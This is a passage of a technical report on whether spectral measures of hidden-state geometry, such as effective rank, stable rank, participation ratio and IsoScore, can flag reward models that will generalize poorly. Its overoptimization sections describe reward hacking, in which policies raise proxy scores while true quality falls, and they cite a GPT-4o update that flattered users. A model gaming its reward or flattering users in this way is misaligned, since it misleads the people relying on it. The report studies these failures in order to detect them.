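# Can spectral measures of representation collapse predict when reward models will fail to generalize?

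## What is a reward model, and how does it fail to generalize?

A reward model is a language model with a scoring layer on top. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use the reward to train a second language model, the policy, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model stands in for human judges, who would cost too much to grade every response produced in training. Its value therefore depends on how well it scores responses unlike those in its own training data, and it often scores them badly. Spectral measures, which summarize how many directions a network's internal activations spread across, are one proposed way to spot a bad reward model early.

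### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons between responses. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. In a typical case, OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a fair share of the labels reflect one person's taste. Many newer teams get their preferences from another AI model instead of human labelers. Either way, a label records only that one response was preferred to another, and both may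 be wrong.

The language model turns each prompt and response into a hidden state h, the vector of activations at its last layer, usually at the last token. The reward head is a single weight vector w, and the reward is the dot product of the two:

r = w·h

Training adjusts w and the network beneath it so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in rewards into a probability. If Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one, the model assigns the label a probability of σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ), and the loss for that pair is −log σ(Δ).

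In a toy example with two-dimensional hidden states and w = (0.6, 0.8), a preferred response with h = (2, 1) gets a reward of 2.0, and a rejected response with h = (1, 0.5) gets 1.0. The difference Δ is 1, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If training increases Δ to 3, the probability rises to 0.95 and the loss drops to 0.05. The loss never reaches zero, so the model can always lower it by increasing Δ on pairs it already orders correctly.

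Adding 10 to both rewards would change nothing, because only the difference between rewards matters, as Lambert notes. Moving either hidden state along the direction (0.8, −0.6) would leave its reward unchanged, since that direction is at right angles to w. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the reward still depends on only one direction. This is a problem for any measure that counts all the directions in use, because most of them may not affect the reward.

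### How the reward trains a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The policy writes n responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning instead updates the policy's weights so that high-reward responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the one training began with, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved. InstructGPT was trained with this penalty to limit how much the policy could exploit errors in the reward model.

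Both methods search for text that scores well, and the search drifts toward text that the preference data covered thinly or not at all.

### What "failure" can mean

People use the word for at least three outcomes, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the others.

The easiest generalization failure to measure is a drop in accuracy under distribution shift. The reward model orders fewer response pairs correctly when the prompts or responses come from a different distribution than its training data. Measuring this drop does not require a policy.

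Overoptimization, also called reward hacking, occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, because a policy's reward-model scores can improve even on held-out prompts while the policy drifts away from what users want. Usage varies, and *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies "over-optimization" to the reward model itself, when its accuracy rises on familiar data but stagnates or drops elsewhere. This report calls that a loss of accuracy under distribution shift.

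A worse final policy is the outcome developers care about most. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. By Lambert's account, a reward model built on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had overpowered the other rewards in training. Offline benchmarks and A/B tests had looked good. An overoptimized policy can also lose only part of its gains and still finish better than it started.

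### The overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the synthetic experiment that most work on the subject starts from. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the experiment used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao et al. trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with both proxy and gold models. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, flattened and then fell.

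With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak score. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, a stricter check than most curve fits get.

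The rise and fall also occurs with human judges, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already reported for summaries that people compared. It can also occur without a reward head. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using an AI judge that graded answers against a written checklist. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than its earlier checkpoint. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the process, but that each round helps less than the last.

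An imperfect proxy does not always produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward may also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the responses that optimization selects.

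Gao's team found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The √log M form explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although plain log M did about as well for the smallest proxy. Under this rule, adding data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. The rule also implies that a developer should let K grow no faster than log M. That advice still needs to be tested in full reinforcement learning, because the experiments selected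 or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

### New prompts and new writers

Hong and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of how reward models lose accuracy. They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from 17 language models, and tested them under four conditions. The test prompts were either the training prompts or new ones, and the responses came either from the same 17 models or from four others. ArmoRM, a reward model whose judgments were treated as correct, supplied all the labels.

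Three of the conditions use Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings: the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, which makes the fourth condition, scored by plain accuracy, roughly comparable. These are the results for the reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

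| Prompts | Response sources | Reported score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | accuracy 0.850 | 85% |
| New | Same | tau 0.705 | about 85% |
| Same | New | tau 0.592 | about 80% |
| New | New | tau 0.587 | about 79% |

When new prompts are combined with new response sources, tau falls from 0.705 to 0.587, a drop of about a sixth. The other three base models in the comparison, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, show drops of between 10% and 19%. New sources alone account for nearly the whole drop, and new prompts alone barely lower tau. This is a problem for the main use of these reward models, because each update to a policy in training makes its responses less like those the reward model was trained on.

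The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The labels measure agreement with another reward model, which may be less reliable on the new responses. The four new sources are also all fairly small models, while the original pool ranges from GPT-4 to much weaker systems, so the new responses may be closer in quality and harder to rank.

Evidence from human labels supports the same conclusion, though. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two human preference datasets. For every pair, they compared how likely the model was to judge it correctly when the pair was in the training subset and when it was not. In the dataset that mixed responses from 21 language models, this difference depended most on which model wrote each response. The reward models had learned which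 language models people tend to prefer, and had to memorize the exceptions. On unseen pairs, they relied too heavily on length and on compliance with the request. Much of their memorization was also of pairs where people preferred one response by a wide margin, which is where it helped least. The Bradley-Terry loss would encourage this because it never quite reaches zero.

Newer reward models still have this problem. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model can match differently styled responses to prompts that ask for those styles. Two 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family ordered only 70% and 68% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

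### The second epoch

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, states that reward models tend to memorize heavily, "causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Cohere gives no figures for the collapse. To avoid it, the company trained in two stages, first for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then more gently on about 350,000 high-quality ones. The InstructGPT team had a related problem within a single epoch. When they shuffled all the pairs together, each response appeared in several pairs, and the reward model overfitted. Lambert writes that training for one epoch is the most common practice because of this overfitting.

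Gao and colleagues did not see this. Training for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one epoch on four times as much data did substantially better. The labels may explain the difference. Gao's came from a single gold model that always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred, so there was no labeling noise to memorize, whereas Cohere's came partly from human preferences. This is a guess that neither report tests. Because the two results disagree, the number of epochs is a poor guide to whether a given reward model has overfitted.

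### What an early warning would have to do

All of these failures are expensive to observe directly. Measuring accuracy under distribution shift takes new responses and new labels. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* that fixed test sets cover too little, and propose labeling only the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. This reduces the amount of labeling but still requires some. Overoptimization can be detected only after optimizing against the reward model and grading the results with a better judge. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the better judge cost 20 times as much as the one used for training.

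An early warning would have to come before that expense. Developers would compute a statistic from a finished reward model's weights, or from its hidden states on some sample of text, and use it to flag a model as likely to fail before anyone trained a policy on it. The statistic would need to take little compute, require no gold labels, and add information beyond the validation loss that developers already compute. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of data. If that held in general, a spectral measure could add little to predictions of overoptimization. It would be most likely to help when two reward models perform similarly on familiar pairs but differently on responses from a new source.

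## How do effective rank and similar measures count the dimensions a model uses?

In a reward model whose hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, a small share of the directions usually holds most of the variation in the activations. Each measure in this section uses one number to summarize how unevenly that variation is spread. Del Giudice (2020) interprets such a number as how many perpendicular directions, all with equal variance, would be equivalent to the uneven set in the data. The measures define "equivalent" differently, and their values for the same hidden states can differ by a factor of a hundred.

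### Singular values and eigenvalues

Suppose a developer runs N responses through a reward model and stacks the hidden states as the rows of an N × d matrix H. Each row is a point in d-dimensional space. Subtracting the average row from every row centers the points at zero.

The variance of the points along the cloud's longest direction is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Among the directions at right angles to the first, the one with the most variance gives λ₂, and so on down to λ_d. The singular values of the centered matrix measure length instead of variance along the same directions, with σᵢ = √((N−1)λᵢ). A flat cloud three times as long as it is wide has singular values in the ratio 3:1 and eigenvalues in the ratio 9:1. Measures built on eigenvalues therefore give more weight to the longest directions than measures built on singular values do, and this difference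 causes a lot of confusion in the literature.

The ordinary rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. This is nearly useless for activations, because round-off error alone makes almost every singular value nonzero. It helps a little to ignore singular values below a cutoff. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) does this for weight matrices, counting only singular values above a millionth of the largest. But a direction just over the cutoff still counts as much as the direction with the largest singular value.

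### The formulas

**Effective rank** replaces the cutoff with an entropy. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, introduced it in 2007 for signal processing. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, then compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each of those k has a share of 1/k, the entropy is log k, and the effective rank is k. Otherwise the effective rank falls between 1 and the ordinary rank. A direction with a small singular value adds only a little to it.

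Roy and Vetterli also proved that rotating the matrix, or multiplying it by any nonzero constant, leaves the effective rank unchanged. This is a drawback when studying reward models, because multiplying every hidden state by −1 while keeping the reward head fixed would reverse every preference without changing the effective rank or any other measure in this section.

**RankMe** is the same formula with a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁷, added to each share for numerical stability. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *RankMe* as a way to choose between image models without labels. A later section covers how well it predicts performance.

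Papers use the same names for different measures. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses "RankMe" for the entropy formula applied to covariance eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Both versions of RankMe are consistent with Roy and Vetterli's formula, which accepts any matrix, but one takes the effective rank of H and the other takes that of H's covariance. *DOTResize* (2025) uses "effective rank" for the number of directions needed to pass 99% of the eigenvalue sum.

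**Stable rank** compares the total with the largest direction:

stable rank = Σσᵢ² / σ₁² = Σλᵢ / λ₁

It depends only on the share of the variance in the top direction. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, point out that for centered data it is identical to another published measure, NE Sum.

**Participation ratio**, which is common in neuroscience, uses all the eigenvalues but squares them in the denominator:

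participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio also equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, cite a rule of thumb from earlier work that if the participation ratio is 30, the 30 directions with the most variance typically explain 70–80% of the total.

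**Alpha-ReQ** measures how fast the eigenvalues shrink and does not count directions at all. It assumes that they follow a power law,

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

and estimates α as the downward slope of a straight line through the eigenvalues on a log-log plot. With α = 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first. A larger α means a steeper drop and fewer directions in use, so it moves in the opposite direction to the other measures. The slope depends on which eigenvalues go into the fit, and Arputharaj and colleagues use a fixed range, from the tenth to the 0.9d-th. A worse problem for an early warning is that Garrido and colleagues found the power law to fit badly when embeddings had collapsed, the very case a warning would need to catch. Alpha-ReQ is also a different quantity from the heavy-tail exponent of a weight matrix, which many papers also call alpha.

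For any centered matrix, stable rank is the smallest of the four counts, followed by participation ratio, effective rank from eigenvalues, and effective rank from singular values. They can be equal only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

### One large value among a hundred

If a matrix has 100 singular values, 99 equal to 1 and one equal to 10, their sum is 109. The large value's share of the sum is 10/109 = 0.092, and each small value's share is 1/109 = 0.0092. The large value contributes 0.092 × 2.39 = 0.22 to the entropy, and the 99 small ones together contribute 0.908 × 4.69 = 4.26. The total entropy is 4.48, so the effective rank is exp(4.48), or about 88.

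Squaring the values first gives one value of 100 and 99 values of 1, which sum to 199, so the large value is now about half the total. The entropy is 0.35 + 2.63 = 2.98, which gives an effective rank of about 20. The participation ratio is 199²/(100² + 99) = 3.9, and the stable rank is 199/100 = 2.0.

The second column of results below raises the large singular value from 10 to 100 and leaves the other 99 alone.

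| Measure | Largest value 10 | Largest value 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 100 | 100 |
| Effective rank, singular values | 88 | 20 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 20 | 1.1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 1.02 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Directions needed to pass 99% of variance | 99 | 1 |
| Alpha, fitted to eigenvalues 10–90 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha, fitted to all 100 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Most of the measures fell steeply even though the 99 small directions did not change. A low value can therefore mean that one direction grew while the others lost no information. Training can produce this in reward models, because stretching the hidden states along the reward head lowers the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs the model already orders correctly.

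If the large value instead stays at 10 and 50 of the small ones drop to zero, the effective rank from singular values falls from 88 to 40, while the stable rank falls only from 2.0 to 1.5. Effective rank is therefore better for detecting lost directions, and stable rank is better for detecting a single dominant one. Alpha misses the dominant direction when it is fitted to the 10th through 90th eigenvalues, because that range excludes the largest eigenvalue.

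The measures differ by as much on real hidden states. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 1,024-dimensional hidden states, before any fine-tuning. At the last layer, the effective rank of the centered states was 823 when computed from singular values and 193 when computed from eigenvalues. The top direction held 13.4% of the variance, which implies a stable rank of about 7.5. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports a participation ratio of 398 and a stable rank of 40 for the internal state of an experimental 130-million-parameter model. Saying that a model "uses 40 dimensions" therefore means little without the formula used to count them.

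### Which activations go into the matrix

So far, each row of the matrix has been the hidden state at the last token of one response, which is the vector that the reward head takes as input. The spectrum of this matrix shows how widely a reward model spreads out the different responses in a dataset. Li and colleagues build the same kind of matrix for ordinary language models, with one row per input text. For reward models, Hong and colleagues apply the singular-value formula to an N-by-d matrix of hidden states, and their definition has no centering step.

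The other common matrix has one row for each token of a single response. Its spectrum describes how a particular model represents that response. *SR-GRPO* (Tang and Yang, 2025) computes stable rank this way and uses it as a reward, which a later section examines. Each response gets its own value, so the measure can be used to compare two answers to the same prompt. In a reward model, however, the head computes the score from only the final row, and the other tokens affect the score only through the computation that produces that row.

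The matrix of token states within a response and the matrix of final states across responses can change independently. A reward model's token states could span many dimensions within each response while its final states for all responses lie close to a single line. Evidence that one spectrum tracks quality therefore doesn't show that the other does.

Some studies pool tokens from many texts. Wang's matrix has about 31,000 rows, one for every token in 256 texts, so long texts count for more than short ones. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes the effective rank of all tokens in a batch and then averages over batches, so the result also depends on batch size.

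When the matrix includes every token, response length limits its rank. A 50-row matrix cannot have a rank above 50, however many coordinates each row has, so length alone may explain part of the difference in measured rank between a 50-token answer and a 500-token one. When Tang and Yang used stable rank to pick the preferred response from a pair, accuracy dropped from 83.85% with the first 512 tokens to 62.59% with the first 128. The choice of formula mattered even more, since stable rank picked correctly 84% of the time on the same task and effective rank only 54.5%. Their paper describes the matrix in one place as covering the prompt and the response, and in another as covering only the response, so anyone repeating the work would have to settle which to use.

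Token position can matter as much as length. Language models often give one token, typically the first, a far larger activation than the others. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows that the top direction then holds at least (c + a)/(c + 1) of the total squared length. Here c is the squared length of that token's activation divided by the total for all the others, and a is the fraction of the others' squared length that lies along that activation's direction. If c is 9, the top direction holds at least 90%, and the stable rank cannot exceed 1.11, whatever the rest of the response contains. A last-token matrix leaves out the first token's activation and so avoids the most direct form of this problem.

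### Layer and outliers

Very large activations in the middle layers can dominate a measure even when the matrix has thousands of rows. At layer 14 of 28 in Wang's model, one direction held 99.5% of the variance. Although nothing was wrong with the model, its effective rank was 1.06 when computed from eigenvalues, compared with about 120 from singular values. The minimum possible value is 1, so the eigenvalue version could hardly drop any further and could not have detected any collapse at that layer.

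Rescaling every token's activation to the same length raised the eigenvalue figure from 1.06 to 309. At the last layer, rescaling barely changed the figure, from 192.9 to 192.2, probably because the model already normalizes its activations there. This is encouraging for reward models, because the reward head reads the last layer, but the result comes from a single model without a reward head. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) instead removes outliers, defined as activations whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean.

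### Centering

If a developer doesn't subtract the average row, the average counts as a direction, and it can be a large one. In the single-layer model above, the average state was more than half as long as a typical state. Without centering, that direction would have held over a quarter of the total squared length, and the stable rank would have been below 4 instead of 40.

Centering can reverse a trend. Wang trained three copies of the model with a learning rate set too high, which damaged them. RankMe fell in all three when computed on centered states, but rose in two of them when computed on uncentered states, as in the original definition. These changes were small, around 2% of the starting value or less. Li and colleagues report much larger swings during pretraining, including a two- to threefold increase in one phase, and found the same pattern across different sample sizes, text lengths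 and layers. A large change would therefore probably appear under reasonable variations in method, but a change of a few percent might be an artifact of the method chosen.

There is a good argument for centering a reward model's hidden states, which means subtracting their average. Adding the same vector to every hidden state changes every reward by the same amount and doesn't affect how the responses are ranked, so there is little reason to include the average in a measure meant to predict ranking errors.

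### Sample size and noise

A matrix of N responses has rank at most N, or N − 1 after centering, and every count in this section inherits that ceiling. The bias starts well before the ceiling. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio:

1/measured ≈ 1/samples + 1/neurons + 1/true

The formula includes the neurons term because a brain recording captures only some of the cells. A developer can record every coordinate of a hidden state, so only the samples term applies. If the true value is 100, the estimate is about 50 with 100 responses, 91 with 1,000 and 99 with 10,000.

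The bias is worse for models with more dimensions, so it also shrinks the differences between models. With 200 responses, true values of 100 and 400 would come out as about 67 and 133, turning a fourfold gap into a twofold one. The rule assumes that the rows have similar lengths and that all the numbers involved are large. Chun and colleagues give a corrected estimator that removes the terms pairing a row with itself, which cause the bias.

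Effective rank has no such simple formula. For 2,048-dimensional image embeddings, Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 samples gave more than 95% of the final value, and they used 25,600 to be safe, or about five to twelve samples per dimension. A preference test set with 2,000 pairs has only 4,000 responses, about one per dimension for a model with 4,096 dimensions, and each pair shares a prompt. Comparing a large training set with a small test set is riskier still, because the difference in size can create a difference in rank. Drawing the same number of responses from each set would remove this problem.

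Noise has the opposite effect, raising the participation ratio, because random variation spreads over all directions and makes the spectrum look flatter. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) encounters both biases when measuring how a model represents words across contexts. Better models also had more noise there, so its effect would not have canceled out when comparing models. The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and compute the participation ratio from the covariance between them, so that noise that is independent in each half averages toward zero.

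### Numerical precision

Most large models compute activations in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The rounding adds slight noise in every direction. This noise matters most when the real spectrum has collapsed, because it then supplies most of the remaining singular values, and the singular-value version of effective rank gives those more weight than other versions do.

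Computing the covariance matrix requires more precision than storing the activations. The computation squares the singular values, so in 32-bit arithmetic, which has about seven digits, rounding error hides any direction whose singular value is below roughly 1/3,000 of the largest. Wang avoids this by summing bfloat16 activations in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Computing the measures and what they cost

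For a reward model, the procedure is short:

1. Choose N responses, with N several times d, and format them as in training.
2. Run the reward model and save the vector that the reward head reads for each response.
3. Subtract the average vector.
4. Compute the d-by-d covariance matrix in 64-bit arithmetic and find its eigenvalues.
5. Take square roots for the singular-value version of effective rank, and apply the formulas.
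6. Repeat with half the responses. If the answer changes much, N is too small.

Steps 3 to 5 take on the order of Nd² operations for the covariance and d³ for the eigenvalues. With 10,000 responses and 4,096 coordinates, that is a few hundred billion multiplications, which one graphics processor can do in seconds. Running an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 10,000 responses of 500 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, hundreds of thousands of times more. Stable rank takes even less computation than steps 3 to 5 because it needs only the largest singular value. Tang and Yang find that value by repeated multiplication, and the operations in each round are proportional to the number of tokens times d.

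Running the reward model therefore takes nearly all the compute, and a developer who computes validation loss already runs it. If the developer saves the hidden states during that run, computing the spectrum adds almost no compute.

The results are easiest to interpret when comparing similar models. Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only between runs of the same training method, because rank is one of several things that affect performance. A wider model can also reach a higher count because it has more coordinates. The usual fix is to divide by the width d, but in Arputharaj and colleagues' simulated spectra, the divided values still fell as d grew whenever the eigenvalues followed a decaying power law. Comparing two reward models built on the same base model, and measured on the same responses, avoids the problem of width.

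## What does isotropy measure, and is low isotropy a fault?

A set of activations is isotropic when its variance is equal in every direction, which means that all the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix are equal. Later evidence mostly contradicts the view, which many researchers held for several years, that anisotropy (the lack of this property) is a defect in language models. If that view were right, an isotropy score would be an obvious early warning for reward models. Part of the dispute came from scores that don't measure isotropy.

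Isotropy and effective rank both depend on how even the spectrum is, but effective rank counts the directions in effective use, while isotropy measures how close the spectrum is to perfectly even. If a reward model's variance were spread equally over 100 of its 4,096 directions, its effective rank would be 100, but it would be far from isotropic.

### An off-center circle

The most common isotropy measure uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Researchers average it over random pairs of activations and call the activations isotropic if the average is near 0 and anisotropic if it is near 1.

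Suppose two-dimensional activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centered on (10, 0). Their variance is 0.5 in every direction, so they are perfectly isotropic. But they all lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so their average cosine similarity is about 0.995. Subtracting the mean moves the circle to the origin and lowers the average cosine similarity to 0 without changing the circle's shape.

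Average cosine similarity can also make anisotropic points look isotropic. Points on a straight line through the origin, half on each side, are as anisotropic as points can be. Yet their average cosine similarity is about 0, because pairs on the same side have a similarity of 1 and pairs on opposite sides have −1.

### The partition score and IsoScore

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, defined a second measure. For a vector c of length 1, they add up an exponential over all the points x:

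Z(c) = Σ exp(c·x)

If the points are isotropic around the origin, Z(c) should be about the same for every direction c. The partition score is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, so it runs from 0 to 1. Checking every c is impossible, so researchers compute Z(c) only for the eigenvectors of XᵀX, where X is the matrix of points.

This score also depends on the mean. For the off-center circle, the exact score is e^−20, or about two billionths, and centering raises it to 1. The score depends on the length of the vectors too. A centered line with half its points at 10 and half at −10 scores 0.00009, while the same line shrunk to 0.1 and −0.1 scores 0.995.

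Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems because it uses only the relative sizes of the covariance eigenvalues. It rescales the list of d eigenvalues to length √d, finds its distance from a list of d ones, and converts that distance to a score between 0 and 1. The steps simplify to

IsoScore = (participation ratio − 1) / (d − 1)

IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale, and it has the same bias in small samples. If the true IsoScore in 768 dimensions were 0.87, a sample of 700 responses would give about 0.44. IsoScore can also be near zero when effective rank is high. The earlier matrix with one large singular value among a hundred has an effective rank of 88 but an IsoScore of 0.03.

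A few very large coordinates can distort all three measures, though not in the same circumstances. Timkey and van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), split cosine similarity into each coordinate's contribution and found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominated it. Real models have coordinates large enough to cause such distortion. Rudman and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, over one collection of text and found that the coordinates of the average ranged from −32 to 198.

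The table gives scores for two cases in which each token has 768 coordinates, 767 of them randomly 1 or −1. The remaining coordinate is 50 for every token in one case and randomly 50 or −50 in the other.

| Measure | Always 50 | Randomly 50 or −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.77 | 0 |
| Partition score | near 0 | near 0 |
| IsoScore | 0.999 | 0.0009 |

The low IsoScore in the last column is correct by the definition of isotropy, because one direction holds most of the variance, but the other 767 coordinates have not collapsed.

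### The narrow cone

Concern about anisotropy began with static word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Mu and Viswanath found that these vectors share a large mean, between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. When they removed the mean and the top two or three directions from two widely used sets of vectors, agreement with human ratings of word similarity improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. The top directions largely encoded how common each word was.

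*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examined the vectors that ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 compute for a word in a particular sentence. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone and suggested that a training penalty on this anisotropy might improve the models, though they already worked very well despite it. Other researchers went further and argued that the cone limits how much meaning the vectors can express.

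Rudman and colleagues remeasured GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT with IsoScore. Every model scored below 0.18, which corresponds to a participation ratio below about 140 in 768 dimensions, so the activations were anisotropic. Studies using cosine similarity had reported that isotropy falls in deeper layers, but IsoScore did not fall significantly. A low IsoScore also doesn't imply that the activations lie in a cone, because the cone comes from a large shared mean, while a low IsoScore comes from uneven variance around that mean.

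### Where anisotropy comes from

Rare words were an early explanation for low isotropy. Training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in a consistent direction, which could drag all the vectors away from the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so have few or no rare tokens. All of them had high average cosine similarity in at least one layer, and it tended to be higher in the models that worked purely with characters or bytes. In three families of speech models, the average similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer.

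Godey and colleagues instead point to self-attention, the mechanism that determines which tokens a transformer draws on. It compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others, and large dot products make attention sharper, concentrating it on fewer tokens. As a BERT model trained, its average query and average key came to point in the same or opposite directions, and its attention became sharper. A shared direction may therefore be useful to the model. The evidence is a correlation, as they acknowledge, and they did not show that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Two of their four vision transformers, ViT and MiT, also had low average cosine similarity, which is hard to reconcile with "inherent" in the paper's title.

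Low isotropy can also arise without self-attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. For ten sentences on unrelated topics, the final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. When the average of the model's token outputs represented each sentence instead, the similarity was 0.453, so the result depends heavily on which vector the researcher uses.

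Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that the vectors of common tokens moved less during training than those of rare tokens in two families of text-generating models. The correlation between log token frequency and movement was about −0.5. The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, a multilingual model trained to fill in missing words.

Researchers still dispute what causes anisotropy, but it is clearly common in transformers that work well. A low isotropy score alone is therefore not a reason to distrust a reward model.

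### Whether anisotropy does harm

Whether low isotropy is a fault seems to depend on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites work in which higher isotropy improved sentence similarity judgments and document retrieval. It also cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that raising isotropy does not necessarily improve text clustering.

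There is a geometric reason to expect this, because moving groups of texts further apart makes the whole set less isotropic. Suppose texts fall into two equally large groups in a 100-dimensional space, with a variance of 1 in every direction within each group. If the group centers lie 5 units on either side of the origin, the IsoScore is 0.19. If they lie 20 units on either side, the groups are much easier to tell apart, but the IsoScore falls to 0.006.

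Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, ran the most direct test, changing isotropy during fine-tuning. They trained BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, three small models that read text but do not generate it, on nine tasks including sentiment classification and question answering. Their loss was

L = task loss + λ(1 − IsoScore*)

where IsoScore* is a version of IsoScore that stays stable on small batches. A positive λ raises isotropy and a negative λ lowers it.

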